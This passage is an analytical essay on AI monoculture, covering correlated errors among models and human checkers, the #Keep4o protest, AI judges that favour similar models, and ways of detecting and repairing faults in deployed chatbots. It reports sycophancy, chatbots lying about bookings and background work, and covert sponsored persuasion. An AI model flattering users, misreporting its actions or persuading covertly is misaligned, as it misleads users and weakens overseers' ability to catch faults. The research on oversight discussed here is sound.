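The losses are often small. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a case with three candidates where the loss is about 4 percent, and one with three firms where each firm's result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also construct cases where the total turns from positive to negative. Sharing a ranking makes no difference in one standard model of ranking errors, and is better under some other conditions. The loss also disappears once the shared ranking is accurate enough, since a perfect one would always select A and B.

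This loss can occur without any malfunction, so it could be difficult to notice. A similar loss can occur when people aren't competing for anything. Suppose a million voters are each right 60 percent of the time, independently, and an assistant is right 70 percent of the time. Every voter who follows the assistant becomes more accurate. But if they all follow it, the majority's accuracy falls from nearly 100 percent to 70 percent.

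### The case for monoculture

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Focusing on hiring, Hedden and Raghavan dispute the most common objection, that monoculture shuts out more people than polyculture, in which decision-makers use different algorithms.

If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whichever algorithms the firms use. The second firm can still hire the first firm's runner-up, because the first firm's choice is no longer available. Whether one algorithm shared by every firm (monoculture) excludes more social groups than 90 different algorithms (polyculture) depends on the algorithms' biases. Under polyculture, people can miss out even if no algorithm ranks them last. For example, an applicant whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job if each firm's first choice is someone different.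 Monoculture may make unfair treatment easier to trace, since one algorithm produces all the results.

The argument about fixed numbers of jobs does not apply to beliefs, because one person accepting a false claim does not stop anyone else from accepting it. A model could therefore mislead its whole audience. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit. They give the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would exclude more people. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Still, the calculation with a million users supports a similar conclusion in a different way, since correlation alone does not raise the expected number of people misled.

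Their reply about human judgment applies much better here. Arguments for polyculture often depend on errors being independent, but people already share cultures, prejudices and information. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates. So the fair comparison is between a population that uses the model and the same population without it. If the correlation between a million people's errors was already 0.05 and the model raises it to 0.10, the effective number of judges falls from 20 to 10. That is a real loss, but far smaller than the fall from a million to 10 that would occur if their errors had been independent before.

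The same reply weakens the example of the assistant that is right 70 percent of the time. If misleading news already made the majority wrong on 35 percent of questions, following the assistant would raise the group's accuracy from 65 to 70 percent. But people in different countries and communities have often relied on different sources. Ten equally large communities, each with a correlation of 0.05 among its own members and none with the others, are together worth about 200 independent judges. If one model also created a correlation of 0.05 between communities, that number would fall to 20, even though no community had become more uniform.

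Hedden and Raghavan also note that a single algorithm can combine the information that many separate ones would have used. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all shared one ordinary estimate. A chatbot could plausibly have some of this advantage because it has learned from many people's writing. Its answer might then be better than the majority opinion of its users.

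Combining estimates removes scattered errors, but not a bias they share or one the developer introduces afterwards. If approval-based training teaches the model to tell people what pleases them, the variety of its original sources offers little protection. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining separate judgments is always practical, since asking every hiring manager for an opinion could defeat the purpose of automation.

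They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks. They cite Kleinberg and colleagues, who show that if firms choose their methods rationally, their combined result is at least half the best possible, and usually much closer to it. Investors and journalists may likewise profit from noticing what others have missed, but an ordinary voter gains almost nothing personally from being right when the majority is wrong. The argument also assumes that decision-makers can judge which source is better for them. Evaluator manipulation distorts that judgment, so a misled user may not want to look for another source.

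Hedden and Raghavan respond to the worry that a single algorithm gives applicants one large target to game. They argue that applicants can also game one firm among many, and that an average of many different scores rewards real improvement, because becoming a better candidate raises every score while a trick that fools one algorithm raises only one.

In approval-based training, the model is like the applicant and the evaluators are like the algorithms. Varied evaluators should therefore make manipulation less rewarding than good work, at least when the model can't tell them apart and use a different trick on each. That protection weakens if one model has shaped most evaluators' judgment, because a single trick may then work on nearly all of them.

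The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling concerns exploration, meaning trying options whose value is still uncertain. They model people who choose one after another between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people abandon it and never learn of their mistake. Under monoculture everyone sees the same record, while under polyculture each group sees only its own. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, monoculture is more likely to leave society unable to identify the better option. For example, if a single group has a 10 percent chance of abandoning the better option, ten independent groups with the same odds have only a one in ten billion chance of all abandoning it.

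This problem is milder in hiring, because firms can't all employ the same favourite candidate and must try other people. But everyone can follow the same advice about a back exercise or a way of teaching children to read. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their result is a strong reason to prefer polyculture in settings like these. They add that many online platforms deliberately show some less certain options, and that variety in what people want can produce enough exploration by accident. A small share of people who don't follow the recommendation can also produce enough exploration, if others learn how their choices turned out.

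## Which human checks stay independent when everyone uses the same model?

A few people outside a model's influence can correct everyone else only if they have kept their own judgment and others listen to them. They can use the model for some tasks. A tax adviser who lets a chatbot draft her letters can still act as an independent check and notice when it misstates the law, as long as she looks up the law herself instead of asking the chatbot.

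Checks that rely on the same model will tend to miss the same claims, even if each stays as accurate as before. Suppose six checks each miss half of a model's misleading claims. If their misses are independent, all six miss 1.6 percent of those claims. If a fifth of the claims fool everyone who relies on the model, and each check still misses half overall, all six miss about 20 percent.

### Who could notice, and what they rely on

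User ratings could expose a misleading model if people learned the truth before rating it, but most people rate a reply too early for that. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations likely to distort users' beliefs got better ratings than average. Ratings work best when users learn the facts before rating, for example when a program fails to run. A developer could also ask for a second rating later, such as the day after a booked flight takes place.

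Paid raters have less reason than users to enjoy flattery, since the replies aren't about their own lives, and they may be instructed to look claims up. But some of them use AI to do the work. In a small 2023 experiment, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. The share may be lower among raters, because summarising is easier to hand over to a model than choosing between two answers. Some developers let a model do the rating. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is appealing because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and models can both label training data and score other models' answers.

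Expert testers look for faults that ordinary users wouldn't recognise. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI gave their judgment too little weight. In other tests, experts write the questions and a model marks the answers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used conversations written by a clinical psychologist with 15 years of experience, but an AI judge scored all 2,100 replies. It also cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which superficial features, above all apologetic wording, shifted AI judges' preferences about safety by up to 98 percent.

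Peer reviewers, who assess studies before publication, could catch a flawed study that declared a model harmless. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that about 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. Detectors make mistakes, and some reviewers may have formed their own opinion and let a model write it up, but any who simply submitted a model's assessment of the paper contributed no judgment of their own.

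Journalists and fact-checkers compare claims with documents and witnesses, and they can warn many people at once. In a Reuters Institute survey of about 1,000 British journalists, published in 2025, 56 percent used AI for work at least once a week. The most common uses were transcription, translation and copy-editing, which leave most of a reporter's judgment intact. False chatbot replies are harder for fact-checkers to find than false newspaper articles, because only the person who receives a reply can see it unless they share it.

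Officials can demand internal records and run their own tests. When the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots before the 2025 election, it compared them with voting aids that didn't depend on their advice, so the test would have worked even if the authority's staff used chatbots every day. Officials do use chatbots. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

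None of this evidence on AI use measures how much independence human checkers have lost. A reporter who uses AI only to transcribe interviews has lost almost none, while one who never uses it may still pick up its claims from colleagues. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test whether checkers now miss the same errors as the models they use.

### When everyone has had the same exposure

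Researchers usually look for a product's effect by comparing people who use it with people who don't. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why this can fail in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, he argued, studies comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Since everyone smoked equally, only differences in susceptibility could explain why some people got it and others didn't.

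Rose distinguished the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of its rate in a population. He compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. Within each group some men had higher pressure than others, but the whole range was higher in London. A study confined to London could explain why one civil servant had higher pressure than another without revealing why civil servants in general had high pressure.

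The same thing could happen with beliefs. If a model leads everyone to underestimate their tax bill by $1,000, and people who are bad at arithmetic underestimate it by another $500, a researcher who compares people with one another will find only the $500 gap and recommend arithmetic lessons. If the model misled only people who were trusting or lonely, the researcher might blame those traits, even though those people would have come to no harm without the model.

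Rose also pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Suppose 2 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each had a 10 percent chance of adopting some false belief, and the rest each had a 1 percent chance. About 2.4 million of the high-risk users would adopt it, and so would about 11.8 million of the others. A safety team that watched only the high-risk users would see roughly a sixth of the cases.

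Not everyone is exposed to chatbots yet, since most people in the world don't use ChatGPT in a given week. But non-users differ from users in age, income and education, and they read articles and talk to friends that the model has influenced. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore mix the model's effect with their other differences, and indirect exposure would make the model's effect look too small.

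Other comparisons avoid this problem. Researchers can compare countries where a model arrived at different times, as Rose compared London with Kenya. They can use interruptions, such as the weeks in spring 2023 when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. A developer can compare a new version with the old one, or keep a holdout group. But comparing versions only reveals what changed between them, so a bias that every version has had would be missed because it would be present in both groups.

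False beliefs can also be harder to detect than Rose's diseases, because people who all share a false belief may not recognise it as false, whereas doctors can diagnose lung cancer even in a country where everyone smokes. But researchers can check some beliefs against a source like the tax code. They need a comparison group only for beliefs they can't check this way, such as most judgments about politics or relationships.

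### The users who defended GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. It permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

Many others had judged GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI had withdrawn one version in April 2025 because it flattered users, and nearly all conversations with GPT-4o in the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues were sycophantic. OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. The campaign could therefore be an example of users resisting a correction after the model had shaped their judgment.

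*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest. The sample contained all 1,482 public English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025, excluding advertisements and duplicates. The posts came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post, developed ten categories together and then categorized the posts separately, with close agreement. About 27 percent of posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described practical dependence on it. Each figure includes the 6 percent that expressed both. Well over half of the posts fitted none of the categories.

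Some users mourned GPT-4o as a friend, and one wrote that it had saved them from anxiety and depression. Others complained about lost work, including one who ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a partner and called its removal without notice a heavy blow. Many objected to losing the choice of which model to use. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half also made demands in terms of rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that mentioned no loss of choice or only hinted at one. Lai treats this difference as suggestive because there were so few posts.

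*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a larger study that covers the whole dispute. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. Wu defined categories and used a language model to sort the posts into them; 57,419 were clear enough to classify. About 40 percent of those gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

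| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Help with work, study or daily life, and a shared history | 11.4% |

GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the posts defended, sorted the posts. Nothing suggests that this biased the sorting in the larger model's favour, but it shows how easily a study of a model's influence can depend on the same company's models. So far Wu has tested only the coding of reasons, by comparing how five models and one person coded 200 posts. The person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from moderate to good across the six reasons in the table. Agreement among the five models would be less reassuring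 if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Both studies support a more charitable reading, in which users had sound reasons of their own. Someone who has spent months learning how to get good results from one model loses the benefit of that effort when the model is withdrawn. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Preferring a warm style can also be a matter of taste.

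Keeman and Keeman tested one factual claim behind the campaign, that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 on a scale from 1 to 10, with no significant difference. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In one conversation where a minor described self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the danger during the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

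So the users may have mistaken a different kind of caution for coldness, or the AI judge may have missed what they valued. All three models scored close to the maximum for empathy, so their scores had little room to differ. The test also used GPT-5-mini instead of the larger models that many paying customers had used, and it didn't measure sycophancy, so it could have missed a drop in flattery.

Neither study of the posts can show whether GPT-4o changed its defenders' judgment, because neither recorded what those people thought before they used the model or compared them with similar people who hadn't used it. Several thousand accounts are also a tiny, self-selected fraction of the service's hundreds of millions of users. To distinguish a preference for GPT-4o from a change in judgment, a researcher could give loyal users unlabeled replies from both models, including some errors that the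 users could check. If they still preferred GPT-4o but caught its errors as often as other people did, their judgment would be intact.

The campaign showed that users who like a model can influence whether it stays in service, since OpenAI reversed its decision within days. If a model won users' loyalty by misleading them, a similar protest would help keep that model in service.

### Asking another model

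A user who doubts one chatbot can easily ask another, which helps if the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
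|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. So did models with the same basic design or a similar size on Hugging Face, where those details were public. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

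Part of this agreement would occur even if the answers were independent. The chance rate is calculated as if all wrong answers were equally tempting, but a well-written question often has one that attracts most people who don't know the answer. Two students who had never met would therefore choose the same wrong answer more often than that rate predicts.

A second opinion can be useful even with this much overlap. Suppose a user checks a false answer with a second model that also gets the question wrong half the time. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, the second model confirms the mistake 30 percent of the time. Otherwise the answers differ, and the user knows that at least one is wrong but not which to trust.

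The overlap also affects companies that use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because the judges marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they mistook for errors.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias with nine judges and 39 other models. They measured the similarity of two models as:

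(observed agreement − agreement expected from their accuracy) ÷ (1 − agreement expected from their accuracy)

The result is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 for models that always agree. It accounts for each model's confidence in each option. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team adjusted for differences in accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of the answers from a Llama model made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

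The team then compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Buying from a second supplier therefore doesn't remove the problem. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind nearly everyone uses.

Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models released by early 2025. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines free text. The team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and almost all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". These answers aren't errors, but the result suggests that models also resemble each other outside tests with fixed answers.

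None of these studies measured whether models mislead people in the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann's results come closer, since all 54 of the other models they tested were sycophantic. A user who tells two chatbots that they like a plan and asks whether it is good may get two flattering answers. The answers would then agree partly because the user revealed a preference, and not only because the models are similar. The second chatbot would be a better check if the user asked it for the strongest objections without revealing a preference.

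### When misled ratings train the next model

When a developer uses ratings as a reward, a misled user's thumbs up helps train the next model. That model then misleads more people, whose approval helps train the one after it.

Five rounds of the mild training in the earlier example, each starting from the updated model, would raise agreement with false beliefs from 30 to 72 percent by Shapira and colleagues' formula, even if the raters never became easier to please. If using the model also led raters to expect agreement, the percentage would rise faster. A developer can interrupt the cycle by adding other rewards, such as one for correctness, or by using ratings only from people who have checked the facts.

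A slower loop, like the one that Qiu and colleagues studied, runs through what people write. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add the errors that people pass on to one another. Each round of retraining changes the average error among people and the error in the model:

people's next error = (1 − δ) × [α(1 − μ) × people's error + μ(1 − κ) × model's error]

model's next error = γ × model's error + (1 − γ) × people's error

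Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is the factor by which errors grow or shrink as people pass them on. Fact-checking and forgetting remove a share δ of all errors, and a filter removes a share κ of the model's errors before they reach anyone. The last parameter, γ, is the weight of the model's earlier training data. If γ is below 1, errors die out whenever:

(1 − δ) × [α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

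Suppose people get 30 percent of their information from AI, checking removes 20 percent of errors, and errors grow by half as people repeat them. Without a filter, the growth factor for errors is 1.08, so they grow without limit. A filter that removes half of the model's errors lowers the factor to 0.96, so errors die out.

This result supports the worry about AI less than it appears to. Without AI, the left side in the example would be 1.2 and errors would grow even faster. Getting more information from the AI slows their growth because it replaces gossip that exaggerates them. If people repeated errors without enlarging them, the errors would always die out. The danger in these equations therefore comes mainly from how people spread information. The equations are also an approximation that holds only while beliefs are close to the truth.

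But this version of the model assumes that all errors come from the existing stock, whereas a developer who rewards pleasing answers adds new errors in every round. Bos and Bosi also analyse a model with a constant error, which is closer to that situation. If people neither enlarge nor shrink errors as they repeat them, and the other numbers stay as in the example without a filter, people's error settles at a little over half of the AI model's error.

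### When people stop learning for themselves

An AI model could weaken independent checks without misleading anyone, by being so useful that people stop learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examines this possibility in an economic model. In the economic model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge specific to the case. For example, a doctor needs to know how diseases work and what is wrong with this patient.

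The result depends on several assumptions:

- Knowledge of the particular case is worthless without general knowledge.
- Studying a case also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but nobody is rewarded for this contribution.
- General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it.
- The AI gives honest advice about the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge.
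- People are rational and put in as much effort as pays off for themselves.

Better AI advice improves each person's decision today but reduces the benefit of studying the case. People therefore study less and add less to shared general knowledge. The next generation inherits less of that knowledge, which makes studying less rewarding, so it studies even less.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the facts that everyone needs. Its development follows this rule:

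next X = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X + contributions from current effort)]

Σ² represents how fast the world changes. Whether X can fall to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people's effort responds to a change in its reward. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

When the stock of knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², and the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. The critical elasticity is 4 because the two exponents are then equal. Halving a small stock cuts the effort needed to a quarter. At an elasticity of 6, it cuts the effort people choose to an eighth, which is too little to maintain the stock, so knowledge keeps shrinking. At an elasticity of 2, it cuts that effort only to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers.

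Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this leads to different outcomes:

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI's advice | Long-run general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | Settles above zero, but lower the more accurate the advice |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Survives if the initial stock was large enough, otherwise collapses |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Collapses from any starting point |

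Collapse is therefore certain only if effort is very responsive and the advice is very accurate. Even without a collapse, better advice eventually makes people worse off. Under a further technical assumption, Acemoglu and colleagues show that welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some point and then falls, though for some parameter values it may fall from the start. They consider deliberately limiting the precision of the advice. In their model, it also helps if people share what they learn more effectively, because each person's effort then benefits more people.

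Nobody has established how elastic learning effort is in real life, but it probably varies by occupation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that minimum years of medical training keep doctors' effort from falling too far, whereas a hobby programmer can stop learning at any time. Scientists and teachers are also paid to produce general knowledge, contrary to the assumption that nobody is.

The most questionable assumption is that AI contributes no general knowledge, since the paper itself cites AI's help in designing proteins. In an extension where AI generates some knowledge, a collapse leaves some knowledge instead of none. AI-generated knowledge would protect society's stock of knowledge better than it protects independent checks, because people who know only what the AI has discovered can't easily tell when the AI is wrong.

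There are early signs that people are contributing less, which is the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found less activity on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI. They also cite Lyu and colleagues, who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Fewer public questions may only mean that people take the routine ones to private chats, but other readers usually can't see and correct a wrong answer there, as they can on a public site.

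## Does scale also make the failure easier to notice and repair?

When one model lies to all the customers of a travel service about failed bookings, the same lie turns up in many complaints, and one update stops it everywhere. If a thousand clerks had each learned their own way of lying, a manager would have to catch and correct every one of them. Wide deployment weakens independent checks, but it could make up for some of that loss by making the failure easier to notice and repair.

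### Many reports and a single repair

Suppose a fault occurs in one of every ten million conversations. A tester who reads a million of them has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. But if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has just one conversation a week, the fault occurs about 120 times a week.

Having more users also makes it easier to tell a real change from background noise. Suppose one user in 1,000 complains about flattery in an ordinary week, and a new version raises that rate by a tenth. Among 10,000 users, complaints would rise from about 10 to 11, which nobody would notice. Among 100 million, they would rise from 100,000 to 110,000, far more than the 300 or so by which the total typically varies by chance.

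Manipulation can work even if most people don't notice it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 frequent readers each choose a book. When participants used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent picked one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent picked one, and only 22.3 percent reported any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its aim, 40.7 percent picked one and 14.6 percent reported bias.

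The published figures imply that about 10 percent of people also reported bias when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, so hidden persuasion raised the rate by roughly five points. Among a million shoppers, that would be about 50,000 extra reports. But noticing the increase requires knowing the ordinary rate, and if a chatbot had promoted certain books from its first day, there would be no earlier rate to compare against.

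Developers can also look for faults before anyone complains. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has a new model write another, and searches the results for bad behaviour. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, including lies about tools, like the one in the booking example. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate after release, though some were much further off. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

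The company does not expect the method to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it shows what a model would write but not what users would come to believe.

A developer who recognises a fault can repair it faster than any profession could retrain all its members. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that, by the company's own count, a single update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations, such as those with people in distress, by 65 to 80 percent.

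### How small a shift can researchers measure?

To find out whether a new version changes people's beliefs, researchers can assign people at random to the old or new version and compare the two groups' averages. Let n be the number of people in each group and d the true difference, in standard deviations. Chance alone makes the measured difference vary with a standard deviation of √(2/n). By the usual convention, a result counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 times that amount. For 80 percent of such studies to reach this mark, the true difference must be 0.84 further out, or 2.8 times the amount in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives:

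n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The table applies this to a 100-point opinion scale on which answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shift in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5.5 | 330 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 160,000 |

A shift of a quarter of a point would move about 0.4 percent of people across the line between support and opposition, if opinions follow a bell curve centred on that line. If the shift affected all of ChatGPT's weekly users, that would be 4.8 million people.

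A university team could easily run the study in the first row but could hardly run the one in the last. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 2,782 people, the AI's remaining effect was estimated at 1.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. A study of that size could therefore barely distinguish an effect of nearly two points from zero. Paying 320,000 people £12 an hour for 15 minutes each would cost almost £1 million.

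Researchers need fewer participants if they ask the same question before and after people use the model. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, about 30,000 people per group are enough to detect a shift of 0.01. The harder problem for outsiders is that only the developer decides which version of the model each user gets. The developer also has plenty of participants, since one percent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million people.

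However, a large sample reduces only random error. Suppose people who like the new version are more likely to answer surveys, and so make up an extra 1 percent of the answers in one group. If their opinions differ from everyone else's by one standard deviation, they move the group's average by 0.01 standard deviations. The study would then report a shift even if the model had changed nobody's mind.

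The comparison also requires a holdout group, because otherwise everyone is exposed, like Rose's population of smokers, and someone has to measure beliefs or outcomes. OpenAI ran a randomised comparison before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but recorded ratings, preferences and usage, so a larger sample would only have shown more precisely how much people liked the model.

A developer who surveys only users' opinions could miss a model that changes what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. In one experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with changes in attitude (0.85) but not with changes in behaviour such as signing petitions (−0.16). A holdout study should therefore measure both opinions and behaviour.

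### Faults that large numbers do not reveal

Users who enjoy a chatbot's fault have no reason to report it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search that OpenAI runs over past conversations. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then try to work out whether the chatbot did something wrong. The chatbot was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, it had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. That lie resembles the false booking confirmation, but this user found out before the conversation ended.

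The judges also found some faults that users apparently could not perceive. But the search starts from a worsening mood, so it is poorly suited to detecting flattery, which usually improves people's mood. The reports of bias in the book experiment have a similar weakness because they depend on shoppers realising that the chatbot favoured certain books.

A gradual shift in users' opinions can go unnoticed because each step is small. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Suppose each of 20 updates moved opinions by 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction. Detecting the effect of one update would take 40,000 people per group, so a team with 10,000 per group would miss most of them. Together, the updates would move opinions by 0.4 standard deviations. A comparison with 100 people per group could detect that, but only if the developer had kept some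 users on the original version throughout.

A fault that affects few people can also be hidden in the average. A shift of 0.22 in 2 percent of users moves the overall average by 0.0044, which takes about 830,000 people per group to detect. Researchers who knew which users to look at would need only 330 of them per group. The simulated therapy model learned from notes which users were susceptible, and a developer could use the same sort of notes to check whether replies differ between kinds of users.

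Harm that appears after the conversation is hardest to trace. Someone who takes bad career advice may regret it two years later, after getting other advice from colleagues, relatives and several newer models. They may never trace the outcome to one reply, and even if they do, the developer may already have withdrawn the model that wrote it.

### Beliefs that outlast the repair

Updating a model changes its future replies but not the beliefs people formed from earlier ones. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when the flattering version of GPT-4o appeared, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even a fault that lasted a few days could reach a large part of them.

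*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people did a simulated medical task with recommendations from a biased AI. People could do the task well on their own, and the AI's errors were noticeable. Even so, withdrawing the AI did not restore the participants' judgment, and they kept making its errors when they later did the task without help.

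Most of a shift in political opinions seems to fade early, while a small part lasts much longer. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40 percent of the shift remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, 14 percent remained after five to ten months. If people had continued to lose 60 percent of the effect every month, only about 0.01 percent (0.4¹⁰) would have been left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and questions.

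Other changes didn't fade during the two weeks that researchers tracked them. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue meant to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was the same after 14 days as immediately after the dialogue. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was slightly larger after two weeks than at first. That study had only about 50 participants, and the later effect was barely significant when two outliers were removed. Neither result is strong evidence of what remains after months of daily use.

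Telling people afterwards that a model misled them may not undo the effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 people, in which a writing assistant suggested text favouring one side of an issue. Participants' attitudes moved towards that side. According to Scientific American, warning people about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the shift.

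Salvi and colleagues tested something similar by letting participants exchange their book for one dollar, then telling them which books were sponsored and offering the exchange again. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book at first. After the disclosure, that share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Some participants may have sensibly kept their book because they liked it. A false belief about a medicine would be a better test, because the correction would give people a clear reason to change their minds.

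### Slower releases and holdout groups

A developer can limit the number of people who need correcting by releasing new versions gradually. If OpenAI had given the April 2025 update to only 1 percent of users until Sunday, about 5 million people would have encountered it instead of up to 500 million. Those 5 million would probably have produced plenty of complaints, since the flattery was easy to see. But a longer trial would not have helped if OpenAI had kept judging the model by how much people liked it, as it did in the trial before the release.

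A gradual rollout delays improvements for users who receive the update later. If the company had spread the October 2025 update over a month, more people in distress would have received unsatisfactory replies during that time.

A holdout group has the same drawback for longer, because its members stay on an older model. The developer can give them urgent safety fixes, but that makes the two groups less different and the comparison harder to interpret. Running an old model also takes hardware and staff. Surveying users about their politics or relationships raises privacy concerns, so the developer would need their consent, and people who consent may not be typical.

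A fair comparison between an old model and its replacement requires the developer to assign users at random, so letting people choose to keep the old model does not create a proper holdout group. After the protests over GPT-4o's removal, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that companies should give users at least several months to change models, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That would spare people some distress, but those who stayed would probably be the ones most attached to the old model. It would also slow repair when the model people want to keep is the faulty one.

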